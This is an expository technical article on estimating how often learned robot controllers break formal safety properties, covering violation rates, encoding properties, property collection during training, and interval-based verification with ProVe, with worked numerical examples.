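# Estimating how often a learned robot controller breaks its safety properties

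## What is being estimated, and why a yes-or-no check is not enough

A learned robot controller, or policy, is a trained neural network that maps a robot's sensor readings and its goal to the robot's next action. Engineers use such controllers for behaviour that is hard to program by hand, such as steering a robot through an unmapped building or moving soft tissue during surgery. A person can tell almost nothing from the network's weights about what the robot will do in a particular situation. Some researchers therefore write down rules that the controller should obey and compute the share of its possible inputs on which it breaks them. Several papers report that share as a probability of unsafe behaviour, but the two are the same only under further assumptions.

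Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller of this kind for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. The network takes twelve inputs: eleven laser distances, spread from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, and the direction of the target. Its three outputs are turning left, going straight and turning right. A configuration is one complete set of values for the twelve inputs. For a robot arm, it would hold joint angles or positions. The workspace is the region where the designers allow the robot to move, here the floor inside the surrounding walls.

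One rule for this robot is that it must never turn right when an obstacle is close on its right. Such a rule is a safety property, which requires the controller's output to meet a given condition for every input in a given region. This property region is usually a box with one interval per input variable. Here the box has a short interval of small distances for each laser reading on the right and the full range for every other variable. There are twelve input variables, so the box has twelve dimensions even though the robot moves on a flat floor. The rules for one controller make up its property set.

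### What reward and success rate leave out

Developers usually train these controllers by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, mostly in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely. This raises the average total, which can go up while rare accidents remain. For example, in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) give an indoor robot +1 for reaching the right goal, −0.2 for a collision, which also ends the run, and −0.01 for every step. A shortcut that saves ten steps raises the total by 0.1, and a collision lowers it by roughly 1.2, including the lost goal reward. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, the shortcut raises the average total as long as it increases the chance of a collision by less than about 8 percentage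 points.

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, state that these methods maximise long-term reward and do not avoid rare large losses. The TurtleBot3 paper provides evidence for this. Its controllers became less safe overall late in training, which Corsi and colleagues attributed to the robots learning shorter and riskier paths. They also compared six aircraft collision-avoidance controllers that all reached the maximum reward, and found that these broke two simple rules on about 5% to 50% of the inputs to which the rules applied.

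Success rate, the share of test runs in which the robot completes its task, has a similar weakness. A controller that fails in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without a failure, and test runs mostly cover ordinary situations. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of navigation controllers that all had very high success rates, with no obvious reason to prefer one until formal analysis revealed differences. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes a robot that generally reached its target but, from one particular configuration, alternated endlessly between the same moves. It stopped doing so when an added obstacle changed its sensor readings.

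A robot can also succeed and break a rule in the same run. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for large models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions, includes a successful run in which contact force spiked and fell within one control step. In an example from *SafeStage* (2026), a similar benchmark, the robot must move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. Moving the can removes the bottle's support even if the can arrives safely on its plate.

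### What a verifier can tell

A neural network verifier is a program for a yes-or-no question: is there any input in this region on which the controller breaks the rule? It works on whole ranges of inputs at once, by constraint solving or by computing bounds on the outputs, so a "no" from a sound verifier is a proof for every input in the region, including those that no test would have reached. In symbols, let $P(x)$ hold when the input $x$ lies in the property region, and let $Q(y)$ hold when the output $y$ is forbidden. For a network $N$, the verifier decides whether

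$$\exists x:\; P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)).$$

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its output should never fall below 0. The input (1, 0) gives an output of −5, so the answer to whether a violation exists is "yes", and the network fails. The paper labels this outcome SAT, for "satisfiable". The TurtleBot3 paper uses the same label for the opposite outcome, a property that holds, so it is easy to misread the results when comparing the two papers.

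If the verifier answers "no", the controller never breaks that rule. A "yes" means it breaks the rule for at least one input, and how informative that is depends on how broad the rule is. If the rule covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one situation, we learn a good deal from a single violation. But "never turn right when something is close on the right" covers an enormous variety of situations, and Corsi and colleagues observe that controllers rarely obey such broad rules everywhere. The verifier would answer "yes" both for a controller that turns towards the obstacle at one point on a grid of a million and for one that does so over half the region. In ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that serves as a standard test case in this field, 34 of the 45 networks fail the property that Marzari and colleagues examined, and a yes-or-no check cannot show which of those 34 fail more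 often.

A yes-or-no check seems to be enough for a safety rule that must hold without exception, because a single violation is reason to reject the controller and the counterexample is what an engineer needs to repair it. Measuring how often the controller breaks the rule would add nothing to the decision to reject it. The check is less helpful when every available controller fails and somebody has to choose among them or find out whether further training helped.

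### The violation rate

The violation rate supplies the missing degree. For a property region $R$ it is

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{volume of the inputs in } R \text{ on which the controller breaks the property}}{\text{volume of } R}.$$

The safe rate is one minus this number. Suppose the TurtleBot3 controller turns right exactly when the target lies in the rightmost quarter of the possible directions, regardless of the laser readings. The violating inputs then fill a quarter of the property region, so the violation rate is 25%. If "close on the right" means that one laser reading lies in the lowest fifth of its range, the same inputs make up only 5% of all the inputs the controller could receive. Both figures are correct, so a reported rate is hard to interpret unless the region is also given.

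Computers represent inputs in finite steps, so one can count grid points instead of measuring volume. For the miniature network above, with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points are violations, or 87.7%. The share is more useful to report than the raw count, which depends on the grid. For one ACAS Xu network, Marzari and colleagues give a lower bound of 2.35% on the violation rate, with at least 99% confidence, and translate it into at least 23,547 violating points at three decimal digits. That count is 2.35% of a grid over two inputs, but the network has five. On a five-input grid with the same step size, the same percentage would be more than 20 trillion points.

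The definition has two limits. First, a single unsafe point has no volume, so the rate can be zero even when such a point exists. A rate of zero proves safety only if the method has shown every part of the region to be safe. Second, the rate doesn't measure whether the controller is useful. Corsi and colleagues found surprisingly high safe rates early in training, when the robot had not yet learned its task and tended to stay still or circle around one spot.

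### Four different quantities

The violation rate weights all parts of the property region equally, but a robot at work encounters some parts more often than others. People who deploy a robot also usually want to know about accidents. At least four different quantities could be estimated, and each requires information that the one above it in the table does not.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it requires beyond the controller and the rule |
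|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of the property region on which the controller breaks the rule | Nothing further |
| Violation probability | Probability that one decision breaks the rule | How often each input occurs |
| Probability of a violation in a run | Probability that at least one decision in a complete execution of the task breaks the rule | The length of a run, and how its decisions depend on one another |
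| Probability of an accident | Probability that a run leads to harm | What physically follows a violation, and which accidents the rule does not cover |

The invented TurtleBot3 controller has a violation rate of 25%. Suppose that in the building where it works, something is close on the right in 2% of decisions, and the target lies in the rightmost quarter of directions in 5% of those. The violation probability is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1% per decision. It could be far higher in a building where all the targets hung on right-hand walls, because the same network might break the rule on most of its close passes.

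A run of 200 decisions in the first building contains 0.2 violations on average. If the decisions were independent, about 18% of runs would contain at least one violation ($1 - 0.999^{200}$). But they are not independent, because the robot faces nearly the same scene from one moment to the next. If violations came in bursts of ten, only about 2% of runs would contain any. If one violating run in ten ended against a wall, such accidents would happen in between 0.2% and 1.8% of runs. Collisions unrelated to the rule, such as those with obstacles outside the laser's field of view, would add to that figure. A network with a fixed violation rate could therefore have a wide range of accident rates.

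Published figures differ in the same way. For a physical robot, Corsi, Kim and Fox report that their verifier left 22.9% of the input volume uncertified, meaning that it had not shown those inputs to be safe, though many of them may be. A shield, a run-time check that replaces an action judged unsafe before the robot executes it, intervened in 7.8% of steps. With the shield switched off, the robot collided in five of 18 runs (27.8%). The collision rate can be higher than the uncertified share because it is a fraction of runs, not of input volume. The term "violation rate" also varies in meaning, and in their simulation results it is the share of test runs with a violation.

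### How the measure developed

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018) proposed estimating the proportion of inputs that violate a property, because this is more informative than knowing only that a network fails. The TurtleBot3 paper brought the measure to robot control in 2021 under the name violation rate, and presented ProVe, a program that computes it by cutting the property region into ever smaller boxes.

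The surgical study by Pore and colleagues, from the same year, applied the method to a simulated robotic instrument that lifts fat tissue off a kidney to expose a tumour. The designers drew a safe workspace around the instrument's path, clear of the spine and ribs, and wrote properties for its limits in each direction. The abstract refers to "the probability of unsafe configurations", but the quantity defined in the paper is the violating share of the input domain. Both 2021 papers call the rate an upper bound on the probability of failure, which follows only if the robot meets violating inputs no more often than uniform sampling would.

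In 2023 Marzari and colleagues recast the task as counting how many of a network's inputs violate a given property. They proved that an exact count is at least as hard as the yes-or-no question, which is itself intractable in the worst case, and offered an approximate method with a guaranteed confidence level. They also interpreted the violation rate more carefully, as the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn uniformly from the property region. That interpretation is correct by definition, but it leaves open whether a working robot's inputs are distributed anything like uniform draws.

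An engineer who wants to retrain a controller or guard it at run time needs to know where the violations are, which a count does not show. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) describes a method that returns a list of boxes in which the controller is safe. The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that no more than a small chosen fraction of each box violates the property.

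All these methods work on small networks, but by 2026 many robots ran on foundation models, very large networks trained on broad data, which no existing verifier can handle. Corsi, Kim and Fox addressed this by splitting the controller. The large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of bounded numbers to a safety module with two layers of 32 units. The module uses these numbers and readings from distance or position sensors to choose the final action. The researchers ran the enumeration method on the module alone and required each property to hold for every possible value of the large model's numbers, so that a misreading of the scene would not invalidate the result. In simulation, the method certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the module's input volume, depending on the task.

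## Writing the safety properties

Every rate in the previous section depends on a formula that a designer wrote. To express "never turn right when something is close on the right" as a formula, the designer has to decide which inputs describe the situation, how near counts as close, and which output means turning right.

### Two standard forms

The simpler form requires an output to stay within a range whenever the inputs lie in a box:

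$$x_0\in[a_0,b_0]\wedge\dots\wedge x_n\in[a_n,b_n]\;\Rightarrow\; y_j\in[c,d]$$

The sign ∧ means "and". Corsi and colleagues give the speed limit of a motor as a typical use.

A controller that picks one of a few fixed actions needs a different condition. Its network produces one number per action, called a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. A score of 3 for turning right means nothing until we know the other scores, so the property compares them:

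$$x_0\in[a_0,b_0]\wedge\dots\wedge x_n\in[a_n,b_n]\;\Rightarrow\; y_k<y_i$$

With two actions, this means that the robot never takes action $k$. With more than two, the designer must also say which of the other scores $y_k$ has to stay below. To rule out action $k$, it is enough that at least one other action scores higher, and Corsi and colleagues word their rule for a robot arm this way. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) requires the forbidden action to score below every other action, which is stricter than "never take it". Suppose turning left scores 3, turning right 2 and going straight 1. The robot turns left, so it obeys "never turn right", but it fails the strict formula because right scores above straight. If the three scores came in random order, right would be highest on a third of the inputs and not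 lowest on two thirds, so the strict formula would double the violation rate. The procedure that Marchesini and colleagues run counts a violation only when the forbidden action has the top score, so it matches "never take it" better than their formula does.

A small addition to the network turns the comparison into a question about one number. In their paper on enumerating safe regions, Marzari and colleagues add an output node connected to $y_1$ with weight −1 and to $y_2$ with weight +1:

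$$y^*=y_2-y_1$$

Then $y_1<y_2$ exactly when $y^*$ is positive. For several actions, Marchesini and colleagues add one node per action, holding $y_i-y_k$, where $k$ is the forbidden action. The controller chooses the forbidden action when none of these nodes is positive. With scores of 3, 1 and 2 and the first action forbidden, the new nodes hold 0, −2 and −1. None is positive, so the controller violates the property.

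The added node also helps when two scores rise and fall together. Suppose $y_1$ varies from 0 to 10 and $y_2$ is always $y_1+1$. Then $y^*$ is always 1, but comparing the ranges [0, 10] and [1, 11] doesn't show which score is higher, because they overlap. A verifier that tracks how both scores depend on the same inputs can establish that $y^*$ is 1. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as independent, so it only places $y^*$ between −9 and 11.

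### Wanted and unwanted conditions

The formulas above describe what the controller should do, but the counting papers use the output condition $Q$ to describe the unwanted outcome. For the miniature network whose output should never fall below 0, Marzari and colleagues write $Q$ as $y<0$. Using the wanted condition, $y\ge 0$, would mislabel the safe rate of 12.3% as the violation rate, which is actually 87.7%.

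The usual software makes this mistake easy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verifier queries, only allows queries of the form "is there an input such that ...". The writer therefore has to negate each property by hand, and negation turns "at least one" into "every". If we want at least one other action to score above $k$, the unwanted outcome is that $k$ scores at least as high as every other action. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds that version 1.0 of the format had no formal semantics (an exact definition of what a query means), so nobody could prove that a program generates such queries correctly. A quick precaution is to run the network on an input where the right verdict is obvious and check that the formula gives the same verdict.

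### Three worked encodings

Corsi and colleagues illustrate the obstacle rule with a simplified robot that has four inputs, the distances to obstacles in four directions. A value of 1 stands for one metre or more. If $x_0$ is the distance on the right, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the scores for turning right and left, the rule is

$$x_0\in[0,\,0.07]\wedge x_1,x_2,x_3\in(0.07,\,1]\;\Rightarrow\;y_0<y_1$$

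The threshold of 0.07 m is the smallest distance at which the robot can still avoid the obstacle by turning the other way, even at top speed. The number in the formula also depends on the sensor scale. On a scale where 1 stood for 3.5 m, the same threshold would be 0.02.

This robot has no input for its own speed, so the rule applies equally to slow and fast approaches and forbids some harmless turns. The rule could also be too lenient if the designers measured the threshold with a stationary obstacle, because that threshold would be too small for a person walking towards the robot.

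Marchesini and colleagues derived a threshold of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the same way for a TurtleBot3 with an obstacle in front. Their rule restricts only the middle laser reading and allows any value for the other ten readings and the target's position, whereas the 0.07 m rule requires the other directions to be clear. Their rule therefore also applies when the robot has obstacles on every side. If a controller could only go left, right or forward and had one such rule for each direction, it would have to break a rule in every such situation, however well it was trained.

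For a robot arm, the threshold comes from the limits of the workspace. Corsi and colleagues trained a controller for the Panda, a commercial arm, with six joint angles and three target coordinates as inputs, all scaled from 0 to 1. It has twelve outputs, two for each joint, which rotate that joint by 2 degrees one way or the other. The first joint reaches its left limit at the value 1. Writing $j$ for joint angles and $t$ for target coordinates, we get

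$$j_0=1\wedge j_1,\dots,j_5\in[0,1]\wedge t_1,t_2,t_3\in[0,1]\;\Rightarrow\;y_{0,\text{left}}<\max(\text{the other eleven scores})$$

Each joint has two limits, so the full set has twelve rules. The exact value $j_0=1$ works if the joint moves in steps that land on the limit. If the joint could stop 1 degree short of the limit, the rule would not apply there and the next step could carry the joint 1 degree too far, so the rule would need an interval a full step wide instead of an exact value. An exact value also gives the box zero thickness in one direction, so we must compute the violating share over the other eight inputs.

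The surgical instrument of Pore and colleagues moves 0.5 mm forwards or backwards along each of three axes, or stays still. Its network receives the state of the gripper, the position of the instrument's tip, the position of the current target and the distance between the two. The researchers list eleven rules in words, such as an upper limit in the x-direction while the instrument approaches the tumour with its gripper open. In the comparison form, this rule could read

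$$g=0\wedge x\in[x_{\max}-0.5\text{ mm},\,x_{\max}]\;\Rightarrow\;y_{x+}<\max(y_{x-},\,y_{x0})$$

where $g=0$ means an open gripper, the three scores stand for moving outwards, moving back and staying still, and all other inputs are free.

The safe workspace is a cylinder, but limits along the axes describe a box. If the limits form a square around the cylinder's circular cross-section, 21% of the square lies outside the safe workspace, and the tip could enter those corners without violating a property. The largest square inside the circle avoids this but gives up 36% of the safe area. Designers can follow the curve more closely with many small boxes, or with slanted boundaries if the verifier accepts them. The network's inputs contain nothing about the shaft behind the tip, so designers can't write a property about it. They have to draw the cylinder so that the whole instrument stays clear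 of the spine and ribs whenever the tip is inside.

### Continuous actions and random choices

The range form suits controllers that output a continuous quantity, such as a speed or a thrust. For example, a rule could require the commanded forward speed to be zero or negative whenever the obstacle ahead is within a given distance. Forbidding one exact value would be pointless, since a controller that may not command 0.437 could command 0.438. Marchesini and colleagues faced this problem with a simulated drone, for which they found rules hard to write by hand. They drew a box of size 0.05 around each state in which the drone had taken a harmful action, and penalised any action in that box that matched the harmful one "up to decimal precision".

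A controller that chooses actions at random can satisfy a property about their scores and still take the forbidden action. Many training algorithms assign each action a probability and sample from these probabilities, which helps the robot explore. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for left, 30% for straight and 30% for right. The property "right scores below another action" holds, but the robot still turns right 30% of the time. Pore and colleagues mention that their agent selects the best action "with some stochasticity", so a violation rate of zero on one of their rules doesn't by itself rule out the forbidden move.

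One remedy is to switch the randomness off after training and always take the top action. Another is to require a margin between the scores. Networks commonly convert scores into probabilities with softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{y}$, where $y$ is its score. If some other action scores higher than the forbidden one by a gap $\Delta$, the forbidden action has probability at most $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$. To keep this below 1%, the gap must exceed $\ln 99$, about 4.6, so the condition on the added node becomes $y^*>4.6$ instead of $y^*>0$.

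### Narrow and behavioural properties

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that verification research has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, especially local robustness, which requires that small disturbances to a given input do not change the network's decision. Such a property is easy to write because it takes only an example input and a disturbance size, but it covers only inputs close to that example and doesn't require the decision to be good.

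To write a narrow property about behaviour, the designer must know the correct response in a small, precisely described set of situations. Corsi and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete set of such properties without deep prior knowledge of the environment. They instead propose behavioural properties, which are broad common-sense rules such as the TurtleBot3's rule about turning right. To write one, the designer needs a threshold and a general idea of which actions are foolish.

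Corsi and colleagues measured six aircraft collision-avoidance controllers against two behavioural rules, which forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right. They also estimated how often each controller would collide. The estimated collision rate was 14.21% for the controller with a violation rate of about 50%, 3.71% for the one at 10% and 0.72% for the one at 5%. A network that satisfied all 15 of the standard, narrower properties had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, so checking the two broad rules was enough to find a controller that was almost as safe, even though it fully satisfied neither rule.

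This is encouraging, but the estimate is based on comparing the controllers' choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous encounters, not on flights. Some agreement was to be expected, because turning towards an intruder is likely to be wrong in that dataset too. The researchers also chose the six controllers from a larger set to spread the violation rates evenly.

Controllers rarely satisfy behavioural properties everywhere, partly because such large regions contain many input combinations that the robot never met in training, some of them physically impossible. Training did not push the network towards sensible choices for those inputs. Sometimes the rule is also wrong for the situation, as when a robot has a wall close on its right and a faster vehicle approaching from its left, and may do best to edge towards the wall. Corsi and colleagues warn that forcing a controller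 to obey very strict requirements can make it worse at its task.

Broad rules can still miss dangerous situations. Marchesini and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than one of their hand-written rules applied to each unsafe state that a robot reached in training. The robot often reached unsafe states that no rule covered.

### Collecting properties during training

*Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) addresses this gap with CROP, a method that writes new properties whenever the robot collides in simulation. A cost signal marks the collision. CROP then goes back one step, to the state $s_{t-1}$ in which the robot chose the harmful action, and builds a box with the interval $[x_i-\epsilon,\;x_i]$ for each input, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. The new property forbids that action throughout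 the box. The intervals extend only downwards, which makes sense for distances, since a nearer obstacle is more dangerous, but there is no obvious reason to do the same for the direction of the target.

Many collisions resemble one another, so CROP merges similar properties that forbid the same action, taking the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds for every input. It keeps two properties separate if, for at least one input, one of the two intervals lies in a danger zone, such as laser readings from 0 to 0.09, and the gap between the intervals exceeds a threshold $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1. In their example, driving forward would cause a collision in both situations, but the properties stay separate because the obstacles are in different places and one laser reading differs by 0.86. The published pseudocode compares a new property only with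 stored ones whose intervals already contain $s_{t-1}$. Those intervals overlap with the new property's intervals for every input, so the test as written could never keep two properties separate. The example suggests the researchers meant a wider comparison.

Merging boxes keeps the list short, but the merged box also covers situations in which nothing went wrong. Two squares of the same size that touch at a corner fill half of the square that encloses them. With the 23 inputs in the CROP experiments, two boxes of the same size touching at a corner would fill about one four-millionth of the merged box. The forbidden action may well be dangerous in the rest of the merged box, but no collision has shown that.

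During training, CROP draws 10,000 random points from each collected box, computes the share of all these points on which the current controller would choose the forbidden action, and subtracts this share from the reward. It clears its list of boxes at the start of every episode to keep the list from growing too long. The designer therefore gets a better-trained controller but no lasting set of properties for measuring other controllers.

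The researchers tested CROP on a simulated TurtleBot3. The controller received 21 laser readings covering the full circle and two inputs for the target, and it had six possible actions. The robot trained among fixed or moving obstacles, in ten independent runs for each method. All four methods used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but differed in how they discouraged collisions. The table gives their results in an environment the robots had not seen before. "Success" is the number of targets reached, and "cost" is the number of collisions.

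| Training method | Success | Cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each collision | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.5 |
| Penalty from CROP's properties | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
| Penalty from hand-written properties | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 | 79.7 ± 30.7 |
| Fixed limit on collisions | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 | 1.8 ± 1.3 |

CROP has the best average in every column, but its advantage over the plain collision penalty is small compared with the variation between runs. Hand-written properties have a surprisingly high cost of 84.9, which the paper doesn't explain. Earlier experiments by Marchesini and colleagues used fewer laser readings and a different test environment. In those, a penalty from hand-written properties, supplemented by a property generated after each unsafe state, led to fewer collisions than a penalty for each collision (17.9 against 25.5). The table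 alone therefore doesn't show that hand-written properties are harmful.

Marzari and colleagues also ran a formal verifier on the trained controllers, using the same five hand-written rules for each. Summed over the five rules, CROP's violation rates were 8% to 9% lower than those of the controllers trained on hand-written properties, and 24% to 33% lower than with the plain collision penalty. CROP did worse than hand-written properties on the two rules against turning left and right near an obstacle. They also convert the lower violation figures during training into "fewer collisions", for instance 11,740 fewer for a difference of 5.87 percentage points. That number is 5.87% of 200,000, so it appears to count sampled inputs on which the controller would have chosen badly, not actual collisions.

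### Deriving properties from hazards and from text

CROP can only learn from accidents that happen in the simulator. Safety engineers usually start from the accidents they want to prevent, and several recent papers apply one of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to robots and to machine learning. Analysts list the losses that matter, then the hazards that could lead to them, the constraints that would prevent those hazards, and the control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that every resulting requirement can be traced to a specific hazard and loss. Hand-picked rules lack such a record of why they were chosen. However, the number of items to analyse in STPA can grow exponentially.

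*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a learned controller for a delivery drone in a forest. One hazard is that the drone comes too close to an obstacle, and the matching constraint is a separation of at least 0.25 m. The analysis produces limits on operating conditions and changes to training, not formulas over the network's inputs. An unsafe control action could be turned into a formula, with its context as the box and the action as the output condition, but the threshold would have to allow for the drone's stopping distance. At its top speed of 15 m/s, the drone covers 0.25 m in 17 milliseconds. If it could brake at 10 m/s², it would need 11.25 m to stop, so a rule against flying on towards an obstacle would have to apply from about 11.5 m away.

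A box formula also can't express everything such an analysis finds. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that analysts consider actions that are wrong in themselves, as well as actions that come too early, come too late or last for the wrong length of time. A property about one decision can't express duration unless the network receives the elapsed time as an input. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a scripting language for properties that span several steps, including liveness, the requirement that the robot eventually does what it should.

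Language models could write some of the properties, but given the results so far, their output needs careful checking. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates requirements from robotics, aerospace and other fields into temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Of its outputs, 86% were satisfiable, meaning they did not contradict themselves, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. A consistency check would therefore miss many formulas that do not match the requirement.

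Running the verifier is not a reliable check either. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines language models that write specifications for ordinary programs from a written requirement and code that may contain errors. If the code is wrong, it should fail verification against a faithful specification, so a pass may mean only that the model copied the error into the specification. The same could happen if a language model wrote a robot's safety rules after seeing how its controller behaves.

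## Computing the violating share by dividing the input region

The methods in this section compute the violation rate using ranges of inputs, because most controllers have too many possible inputs in the property region to try each one. With a thousand steps per input, five inputs give 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 12 days to check at a billion evaluations per second, and twelve inputs give 10³⁶. The methods compute limits on what the network can output anywhere in a piece of the region. If those limits are too wide to show whether the piece satisfies or violates the property, they divide it into smaller pieces.

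### Carrying intervals through a network

Each neuron multiplies its incoming values by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose we only know that an incoming value lies between $l$ and $u$. After multiplication by a weight $w$, it lies between

$$\max(w,0)\,l+\min(w,0)\,u \quad\text{and}\quad \max(w,0)\,u+\min(w,0)\,l.$$

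Multiplying an interval by a weight scales both ends, and swaps them if the weight is negative. Adding the lower ends and the bias gives the lower end of the sum, and the upper end works the same way. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so we can apply it to each end separately. Repeating these steps layer by layer is called interval propagation, and it produces an interval that contains every output the network can give for inputs in the box.

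The interval is usually wider than the network's true output range. For example, a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 could have two hidden neurons that compute $2x$ and $x$, and output the first minus the second. The output always equals $x$, so it lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation gives [0, 2] and [0, 1] for the neurons and therefore [−1, 2] for the output. The lower bound of −1 comes from subtracting the second neuron's value at $x=1$ from the first neuron's value at $x=0$, but no single input produces both values. The same loss of precision occurs when a verifier treats two action scores as independent, but here it can happen in every layer.

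Cutting the input range reduces the error. For $x$ between 0 and 0.5 the output interval is [−0.5, 1], and for $x$ between 0.5 and 1 it is [0, 1.5]. Together they cover [−0.5, 1.5], which overshoots the true range by half as much as before. If negative outputs were forbidden, this single cut would prove the right half safe. In a two-input example from Corsi and colleagues, halving one input's range tightens the output interval from [6, 56] to [8, 54]. That improvement is small, and a program may need many cuts before it can decide whether any region is safe.

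### ProVe step by step

ProVe, the program that Corsi and colleagues built around this idea, starts with the property region as a single cell. It then repeats four steps:

1. Cut every remaining cell in half along one input.
2. Propagate each new cell through the network to get an interval for every action's score.
3. Compare the intervals. A cell is safe if the forbidden action's highest possible score is below some other action's lowest possible score. It is violating if the forbidden action's lowest possible score is above every other action's highest. If neither holds, the cell is undecided.
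4. Set the safe and violating cells aside, add the volume of the violating ones to a running total, and return to step 1 with the undecided cells.

The cells don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands at once. ProVe stores the cells as rows of a matrix and halves all of them with one matrix multiplication.

ProVe could go on splitting some cells forever, because the border between safe and violating inputs runs through them. Corsi and colleagues therefore set a smallest step, ε, below which ProVe stops splitting, which guarantees that the program will finish. For the TurtleBot3 they used the precision of its laser sensor, since the robot can't distinguish readings closer together than that. For the Panda arm they used the 2 degrees by which a joint moves in one step. A smaller ε gives a more precise answer, but time and memory grow exponentially in the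 worst case. Eleven laser readings with 350 distinguishable distances each would allow about 10²⁸ combinations, so ProVe is only practical if it can classify most of the region in large pieces.

The splitting rule printed in the paper also leaves a gap between the two halves. With ε = 0.01, it splits the interval from 0 to 1 into [0, 0.49] and [0.51, 1], which leaves out 0.5. On a grid of sensor values, the second half could reasonably start one step after the first ends, but here it starts two steps after. If the program follows the printed rule, a violation rate of zero does not rule out violations in the gaps.

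Corsi and colleagues compared the speed of ProVe with that of Neurify, an earlier verifier, on the 15 standard properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft system. Neurify took about seven hours in total and ProVe took 19 minutes, making ProVe 22 times as fast. A single property accounted for three quarters of Neurify's time. Without that property, ProVe was 7.5 times as fast, and it was slower than Neurify on four of the 15 properties. The researchers attributed the slower results to the time it takes to load data into the GPU's memory, which matters most when a property is quick to check.

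### A worked example

Suppose a controller has two inputs, $a$ between 0 and 0.4 and $b$ between 0 and 1, and the score for the forbidden action minus the score for the safe one is

$$d=a-0.5b.$$

The controller breaks the property when $d$ is positive, which happens when $b<2a$. These inputs form a triangle with area 0.16 inside a box with area 0.4, so the true violation rate is 40%.

A program that doesn't know this starts with the whole box. The lowest possible $d$ is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the highest is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, so the box is undecided. Halving both inputs gives four equal cells:

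| Cell | Lowest $d$ | Highest $d$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ in [0, 0.2], $b$ in [0, 0.5] | −0.25 | 0.2 | Undecided |
| $a$ in [0, 0.2], $b$ in [0.5, 1] | −0.5 | −0.05 | Safe |
| $a$ in [0.2, 0.4], $b$ in [0, 0.5] | −0.05 | 0.4 | Undecided |
| $a$ in [0.2, 0.4], $b$ in [0.5, 1] | −0.3 | 0.15 | Undecided |

One quarter of the box is certainly safe, and no part is yet certain to violate the property, so the rate lies between 0 and 75%. The program leaves the safe cell alone and splits each of the other three in half again along both inputs. The next table counts the results as if the program had divided the whole box evenly.

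| Equal cells | Safe | Violating | Undecided | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 and 75% |
| 16 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 18.75% and 62.5% |
| 64 | 32 | 18 | 14 | 28.1% and 50% |

Intervals are exact for this formula because $a$ and $b$ each appear only once. The cells remain undecided because the line $b=2a$ runs through or touches them. In a real network, a cell can also be undecided because its interval is too wide, even though every input in it is safe.

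The last rows of the table also show why the method needs much more computation as precision increases. Each round halves both inputs, which quadruples the number of equal-sized cells but only doubles the number of undecided ones, so the undecided share halves. Five more rounds would bring that share below 1%, with about 450 undecided cells. For a property with five inputs and a border of similar extent, reaching the same precision would leave about 7.5 billion undecided cells, because each round would multiply their number by 16.

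### What happens to the undecided cells

If the program stops at 16 cells, we know only that the violation rate is between 18.75% and 62.5%. We get the lower bound by leaving the undecided cells out of the violating total, and the upper bound by counting them as violating. Anyone who reports only one of these numbers has to state which bound it is.

In their formal definitions, Corsi and colleagues count a cell towards the violation rate only if its whole output range breaks the property, and towards the safe rate only if its whole output range satisfies it. The two rates add up to 100% only when no undecided cells remain, although Corsi and colleagues describe them as complementary. After 16 cells in the example, the violation rate by this definition is 18.75%, the safe rate is 37.5%, and the remaining 43.75% is undecided. For a safety claim, the useful number is 100% minus the safe rate,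 which is 62.5%.

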